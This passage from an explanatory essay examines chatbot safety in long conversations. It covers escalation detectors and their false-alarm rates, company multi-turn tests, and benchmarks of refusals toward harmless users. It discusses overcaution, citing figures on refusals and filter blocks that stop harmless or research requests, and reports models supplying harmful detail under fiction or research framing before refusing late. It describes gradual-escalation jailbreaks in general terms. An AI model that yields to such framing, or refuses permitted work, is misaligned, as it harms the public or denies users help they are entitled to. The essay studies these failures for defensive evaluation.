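Suppose three messages in a row score 1, 1 and 2 points above the usual level. None is alarming alone, but the total reaches 4. If one odd message is followed by several ordinary ones, the total falls back towards zero. When the total is high but inconclusive, the detector also simulates how the conversation might continue with an attacker and with a benign user, and compares the two. Across three collections of attacks, the detector raised the alarm about one turn before the model complied, with false alarms on 6.6% to 8.0% of benign conversations.

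A running total suits gradual attacks, but it would also grow during a homework conversation in which each question is a little riskier than the last. The benign twins don't test this properly because, although they match each attack's topic and length, they didn't have to move towards a sensitive question. Yan and colleagues argue that the path of the conversation is the only remaining difference between an attack and its twin, but GPT-4o wrote the benign twins and other programs wrote the attacks, so writing style could also distinguish them.

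The ideal comparison would use pairs of conversations that move equally far towards the same sensitive subject and differ only in what the user wants.

### Detectors on real traffic

All these benign conversations are at least partly synthetic. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) show how much that can inflate a detector's measured performance. They adapted an existing method that pairs a user's message with an agreeable reply and calculates how training on the pair would change the model. If the change resembles the one that known unsafe requests produce, the message gets a high score. The detector uses only the user's messages, and a conversation's score is that of its highest-scoring stretch.

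People wrote the 537 attack conversations. The first comparison used 183 harmless conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about subjects such as cooking and travel. The second used 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, chosen to match the attacks in length.

When scoring used stretches of three messages, a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen synthetic conversation 98% of the time. Against real conversations, this fell to 76%; chance would give 50%. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations wrongly flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

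Realism is only one reason for the difference. Most of the synthetic conversations had just two turns, which gave them fewer chances to produce a high score. Some of the WildChat conversations also contained jailbreak text, so a few of the "false" alarms may have been correct. But such conversations are unlikely to have made up most of the sample, and a threshold that flags nine in ten real conversations is useless in any case.

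Scoring more of the conversation at once didn't consistently help the detector. On Llama 3.1 8B, it worked best when it scored each user message separately and worst when it scored long stretches or the whole history, perhaps because ordinary messages diluted the suspicious ones. On Qwen2.5 7B, scoring the whole history worked best, though no setting did much better than chance. A company would therefore have to retest such a detector for each model.

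Sheta and colleagues ran an automated attack that escalates gradually and kept the 149 conversations in which it succeeded. When the detector scored each message separately, it could not distinguish these attacks from ordinary chats. When it scored stretches of three messages, an attack scored higher than an ordinary chat only about 31% of the time, so the detector usually rated the attack as less suspicious.

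The researchers suggest that these attackers wrote in neutral, formal language and left the harmful content to the model's replies, while real people are often emotional or blunt. This fits the long adversarial conversations, where the user's messages looked safer as the replies got worse. If so, a detector of this kind could flag an upset person who drifts into a sensitive subject but miss a careful attacker who planned to get there.

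### Why most alarms would be wrong

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare enough. For example, a detector might catch 95% of attacks and raise a false alarm on 1% of other conversations. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 conversations would include 100 attacks, and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also raise 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 conversations, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, would be correct.

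In general, if r is the share of conversations that are attacks, d is the share of attacks that the detector catches and f is its false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are correct = (r × d) ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

The next table applies this formula to the published detectors, still assuming one attack per 1,000 conversations.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
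|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 95% | 1% | 8.7% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 78.6% | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| Yan and colleagues, on their largest collection | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| Sheta and colleagues, best setting on WildChat | 50.8% | 10% | 0.5% |

In its own paper, the first published detector has a precision (the share of alarms that were correct) of 93.5%. The difference from the table comes entirely from the mix of conversations, because half of the paper's test set was unsafe. Only the last row's false-alarm rate comes from real conversations, so the other two published detectors might do worse in practice.

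The results depend heavily on the assumed frequency of attacks. If 1 conversation in 100 were an attack, about 49% of the assumed detector's alarms would be correct. At 1 in 1,000, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,010 to match that percentage.

An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users the detector wrongly flags. Suppose 1% of the harmless conversations drift towards a sensitive subject, and the detector flags half of those because they resemble attacks. These conversations would account for about 500 of the 999 false alarms. The overall false-alarm rate would still be 1%, but a user whose conversation drifted would have a 50% chance of being flagged.

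Some of those alarms might be useful. The calculation counts an alarm as false if the user had no plan, but the developer would still want to know that a drifting conversation was about to produce instructions nobody should receive. An alarm that only makes the model check its next answer has to be right about the content, while one that leads to action against the user also has to be right about intent. To measure how often a detector mistakes drift for deliberate escalation, a developer could train it on other data and then test it only on harmless conversations that become more sensitive, such as the 600 in *TRACE*.

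## Developers' tests and safeguards, and their cost to ordinary users

When a detector flags a drifting conversation, the model still has to reply, and it can fail by giving out material it should withhold or by refusing someone who had an ordinary reason to ask. AI companies have published tests of both failures, but their multi-turn tests concentrate on the first.

### OpenAI on long conversations

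In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

OpenAI's admission is good evidence that the problem exists, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. It doesn't show how large the problem is, since OpenAI gave no failure rate and didn't say how many messages it takes for reliability to fall. The word "degrade" doesn't identify a cause either, and several of the explanations discussed earlier could account for the change.

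In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that it had trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when interpreting a later request. It had also added a way to carry some of those signs into new conversations. The table shows how much the share of safe responses increased in OpenAI's internal tests.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
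|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI published no baseline rates, so a gain of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. If the gains are relative, ChatGPT responded safely in at most about 67% of the long self-harm conversations before the update, because 67% × 1.5 is already 100%, so it failed in at least a third of them. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. OpenAI constructed these conversations to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be much lower.

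The update also addresses a somewhat different problem from the one OpenAI described in August. In the hotline example, a long history leads the model to give an answer it should have withheld, which is a positive context effect. The May tests measure whether the model becomes more careful when a request that looks ordinary alone is worrying given what the user said earlier, as when the angry employee asks when the car park empties. The context effect there should be negative. A model could become much better at handling such requests and still loosen its standards over a long, friendly conversation.

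The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so the reported gains don't apply to homework conversations that drift towards a hazardous procedure. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity in future.

### Notes that pass between conversations

Someone might talk about wanting to hurt a relative in one chat, then open another the next day and ask a question that seems harmless. If the model can't access the first chat, it has no reason to be careful.

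As a safeguard, OpenAI uses safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about the worrying part of a conversation, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. The system keeps each note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental-health experts helped decide when to write a note, how much earlier context it should cover and how long it should remain relevant. OpenAI distinguishes these notes from ChatGPT's general memory, which personalises replies.

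This could help with changes that happen over many separate chats, like the one alleged in the lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. How much it helps with a change that takes months would depend on how long the notes last, which OpenAI doesn't specify.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score leaves room for a fair number of errors. For example, if every summary had scored either 5 or 3, a third would have scored 3. Mistakes in a summary matter more than mistakes in an ordinary reply because they carry over into later conversations. If a novelist's villain plans a poisoning, the summary might record the plan as the novelist's own.

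OpenAI also tested whether the notes made everyday chats worse and found no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. That is reassuring about typical users, but the test would be unlikely to detect harm to the few who have a mistaken note, since their experience would barely change the average.

### Anthropic's multi-turn tests

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report of safety and capability tests, with each major model. For the multi-turn tests, the company's policy experts write a description of a user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. A conversation passes only if the model under test meets the standard of appropriate behavior for that subject throughout.

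These simulated users try to steer the model towards a harmful outcome over a series of turns, so the tests measure resistance to deliberate escalation. Anthropic runs the tests without the monitoring and filters it adds to its products, both through the API with no system prompt and with the instructions used on Claude.ai.

The table combines results from Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, and Claude Opus 5, released in July. The single-message column gives the share of risky requests for which the reply did not contribute to harm.

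| Model and subject | Single messages, API | Conversations, API | Conversations, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, self-harm | 98.8% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Opus 5, self-harm | 99.3% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5, child safety | 99.95% | 88% (± 3) | 96% (± 2) |
| Opus 5, child safety | 100% | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) |

Opus 5's scores of 99.3% for single replies and 69% for conversations measure different things, so the gap does not necessarily show that the model gets much worse as a conversation goes on. A conversation gives the model more chances to fail, but that explains only part of the gap. If each reply had a 99.3% chance of passing, about 93% of ten-reply conversations would pass. The standard for conversations is also broader, because a reply can be inappropriate without contributing to harm. Anthropic's reviewers found that Opus 5 sometimes gave too much detail,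 but also that it wrote long, roundabout replies to people in distress and speculated about diagnoses. Some failed conversations may therefore have involved clumsy support and no dangerous information.

Both models did far better on self-harm tests with the Claude.ai instructions. For Opus 5, Anthropic had added instructions not to name methods of self-harm, not to diagnose the user and to be concise where appropriate. These instructions may not explain all of the improvement, because Opus 5 always reasons before replying on Claude.ai, while the API figure combines tests with and without reasoning. People using another company's app built on the same model may still get the weaker responses, and Anthropic urges developers to add comparable safeguards.

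The reviewers' remarks on timing are the part of the cards most relevant to drift. In cybersecurity conversations, Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns early, for instance by asking what the work was for before starting it. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, more often helped step by step until a step was clearly harmful. In conversations about surveillance, Sonnet 5 built a scheme for profiling people but declined to apply it to real social media posts. Anthropic gives no counts, so readers cannot tell how often the models behave in these ways.

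Opus 5 sometimes refused too late. When a simulated user asked how abusers groom children and said the question was for research, it supplied detailed material framed as prevention, then refused in later turns as the user's bad intent became more apparent. Across several subjects, its failures were concentrated in requests presented as a mock-up, fiction or role-play. A user who drifts into a sensitive topic while writing a story also frames requests as fiction, but does so sincerely.

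Progress is uneven from one release to the next. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Its results on child safety and mental health were about the same.

### What caution costs in these tests

Anthropic also tests how often its models refuse harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Opus 5 declined 0.09% of them through the API and 0.47% on Claude.ai. Sonnet 5 declined 0.59% and 1.54%, slightly more than Sonnet 4.6 in each case. The increase came mainly from questions about explosives, including some on safety procedures and regulation.

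These rates are low, but they come from single messages, and the people in Anthropic's multi-turn tests have harmful aims. Neither kind of test measures how often Claude refuses an innocent user whose conversation has drifted into a sensitive topic. Such a user may look much more suspicious than someone who asks a single sensitive question.

Filters outside the model add to the refusals. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters passed requests on certain subjects to an older model, Opus 4.8. Rerouting is milder than a refusal because the user still gets a reply, though from a less capable model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company said that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests and were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

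Later changes suggest that many of these blocks were unnecessary. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, and if people were sending similar requests, more than half of the earlier blocks added nothing to robustness as Anthropic measures it. The filters still stop most biology research tasks, so a student whose questions become more technical could be blocked despite doing nothing wrong.

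### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model trained to sort requests by their wording does well when the wording shows what the user wants, but a pupil doing homework and someone using homework as cover could send the same words.

With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method that assesses the content of the answer instead. A model trained this way can explain why a type of reaction runs out of control while withholding the conditions needed to cause it, whoever is asking.

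A simple calculation shows why this helps when intent is unclear. Suppose that p is the probability that the user would misuse an answer:

value of a reply = (1 − p) × benefit to an honest user − p × harm if misused

In this invented example, a full answer has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 1,000, a general answer has a benefit of 7 and a harm of 10, and a refusal scores zero on both. The full answer is best if the chance of misuse is below about 0.3%, refusing is best if it is above about 41%, and the general answer is best in between. The model therefore doesn't need to distinguish a 1% chance of misuse from a 30% chance, which it probably couldn't do from the conversation.

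The advantage depends on having a general answer that keeps most of the benefit and removes most of the harm. Such an answer plausibly exists for the chemistry question and the novelist's scene, but there isn't one in the car park case. There, only the employee's earlier messages make the answer dangerous, so a model that judged only the answer would give it to her.

A series of partial answers can also add up to most of a full answer, even if each one stays within the limits. To prevent this, the model has to consider what it has already said. The models trained in *TRACE* do this by judging the whole conversation before each reply.

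### When a model misreads a harmless user

*CarryOnBench*, the benchmark in *Useless but Safe?*, measures how caution disadvantages users whose questions sound worse than they are. For instance, a user might ask how to impersonate a celebrity on social media, then explain that it is for a marketing course. The researchers gave every simulated user a harmless purpose, taken from descriptions that people had written and checked.

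The benchmark has 398 opening questions and 5,970 conversations of 4 to 12 turns, counting both user and assistant turns. The researchers fixed in advance what kind of message the user would send at each turn, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the messages. In some conversations, at least one message clarified the user's purpose. In the others, the user only objected, rephrased the question or said something like "okay". Three human raters checked a sample of 425 user turns and, by majority vote, judged 82.1% of them natural.

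To measure usefulness, the researchers made a checklist for each question of about 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose. They had five models answer the question with that purpose in mind, discarded harmful answers, broke the rest into single items and removed any that could enable misuse. The score is:

useful information = items supplied in at least one reply ÷ all items on the checklist

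If a model supplies 3 of 18 items in its first reply and 5 new ones later, it scores 8/18, or 44%. Repeated items do not add to the score.

The researchers tested 14 models in 2026, and the table gives scores for five of them. The last column shows how often a judge model rated the opening reply as harmful, followed by how often it rated at least one reply as harmful in the whole conversation with clarification.

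| Model | First reply | Purpose given at the start | Conversation without clarification | Conversation with clarification | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 28.5% | 49.9% | 7.9% → 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 42.8% | 65.4% | 4.3% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 31.4% | 57.4% | 18.1% → 51.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 15.3% | 52.5% | 5.6% → 28.9% |
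| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% → 65.0% |

The 14 models' first replies supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the useful information. Every model supplied more when the user stated the purpose at the start, so the models had been withholding information they could provide. After clarification, 13 of the 14 did better than when the purpose was given at the start. The researchers conclude that accumulated context can work better than explaining everything at once. But the conversations averaged four replies, which gave the models more room to cover the checklist than a single reply.

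Comparing the two kinds of conversation avoids this problem because both have the same range of lengths. Clarification made a difference of 17 to 37 points, depending on the model. An honest explanation can therefore undo much of the harm of a mistaken refusal, if the user stays to give one.

With clarification, however, between 12% and 67% of conversations contained a reply that the judge rated harmful, even though no user wanted anything harmful. This is direct evidence, though only from simulations, that a model can give people with innocent aims material it should withhold. The risk varies greatly by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 became much more useful while its rate of harmful replies rose by only about 4 percentage points, compared with 56 for Qwen3-Next-80B.

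Clarification doesn't account for the whole increase. The judge scored each conversation from 1 to 5 by its worst reply, and more replies mean more chances for a bad one. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the average worst score rose by 2.4 points with clarification and by 1.8 points without it. Every conversation also opened with a question that sounded harmful, whereas a drifting conversation starts from an ordinary subject. A model might therefore treat later questions in a drifting conversation more generously or with more suspicion.

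An initial refusal gave little lasting protection. With clarification, conversations that opened with a complete refusal reached about the same worst harm score as those that opened with a helpful answer. A test that stopped after the first reply would have counted the refusals as safe.

Replies to a message that explained the user's purpose scored 16.4 points higher for useful information than the model's average reply, while replies to an objection scored 7.1 points lower. The researchers call the drop a penalty for frustration, and they interpret the even lower scores after "okay" or a pause as a sign of suspicion. A simpler explanation is that these messages ask for nothing new. A good assistant might reply to "okay" in one sentence, which would score close to zero on the checklist.

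### Whether users stay after a refusal

Clarification can help only if the user sends another message. Kireyev estimated how refusals affect whether real users continue a conversation. He used public chat logs to find near-identical messages that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, then compared how often users continued in each case, adjusting for the message's content and moderation score.

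People who send risky messages tend to leave sooner whatever the reply, so a simple comparison overstates how much refusals drive users away. For Koala-13B, an older open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. Adjusting for this tendency reduced the difference to about 3 points.

He analysed 15 models, some of them in more than one set of logs, and got 13 precise estimates. In seven of these, a refusal made users between 3 and 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was 17.4 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 13.4 for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in riskier conversations, so the effect depends on the users as well as the model.

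These models are old; the newest in the main results, GPT-4.1 mini, dates from 2025 and showed no clear effect. The logs also come from research sites that attract enthusiasts. Refusals have changed since then. Anthropic's reviewers found that Opus 5 often explains why a request is a problem where Opus 4.8 would decline flatly, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for refusals that give a reason. Kireyev also measured only refusals of the opening message. A person who has been talking for an hour might be more willing to explain themselves, or might feel more rejected.

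Whether a user stays or leaves after a refusal doesn't by itself show whether the outcome was good. In the riskier logs, 78% of the non-empty messages that GPT-3.5 Turbo users sent after a refusal retried or escalated the request. The study measures whether users continued, not whether they got the help they needed. A company loses business whenever a user leaves, but the effect on safety depends on which users leave.

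### Four ways to reply to a drifting conversation

When a conversation gradually reaches a sensitive question, the model can answer in full, answer in part, ask about the user's purpose or refuse. No published study compares all four responses in such conversations, so the choice has to be based on evidence from similar cases.

Answering in full is right more often than a cautious developer might expect. Most steps in a drifting conversation are harmless, and a model that became wary whenever a subject turned sensitive would mostly inconvenience people like the pupil. The test is whether the answer would be acceptable if a stranger asked the same question with a plausible reason. A model should not refuse just because the user reached the question gradually.

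A partial answer works when the subject is legitimate and only the detail is dangerous, and it avoids accusing anyone. But the user may not realise that something is missing, and may rely on an incomplete answer or keep asking for what the model will never provide. Saying plainly what it has left out would solve both problems, though the explanation can itself reveal too much. Opus 5 once explained its refusal to help with fake social media accounts so thoroughly that the user could have learned how platforms detect them.

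Developers disagree about whether models should ask users their purpose. In its published rules, OpenAI instructs its models not to question users as a way of deciding whether to refuse, while Anthropic's reviewers counted Sonnet 5's early questions as an improvement. *CarryOnBench* gives some support to asking, because explaining the purpose increased useful information with less loss of safety than repeating the question with the purpose worked in. But its simulated users were designed to be honest, whereas a real user could falsely claim to be taking a marketing course. Opus 5's failures with innocent-sounding framings show the risk of accepting such claims too readily.

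Asking users why they want information is therefore most useful when different honest answers would call for different replies and a false answer would do limited harm. It is pointless when the model should withhold the material from everyone, since no explanation would change the reply. Asking also works better early, before the model has supplied most of what the user might misuse.

A model should refuse requests for that prohibited material and requests that the user has already tied to a harmful aim. Lu and colleagues limited how far the model could move internally from its assistant character. This might make it more likely to refuse when it should, but a developer would still have to decide when that is. The wording of a refusal also matters, because the repeated refusals that Deng and colleagues observed gave the user nothing to respond to.

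The employee's question about the car park is the hardest of the three invented cases. A full answer might help her frighten someone, and a partial answer makes little sense because she is asking for a time of day. A flat refusal would withhold something she could learn by looking out of the window, and it might end the conversation. The model could decline to help with timing and return to her earlier statement that she wants her colleague to be afraid. If she only meant that she dreads meeting him on the way to her car, she can say so, and the model can help her plan a safer way to leave.
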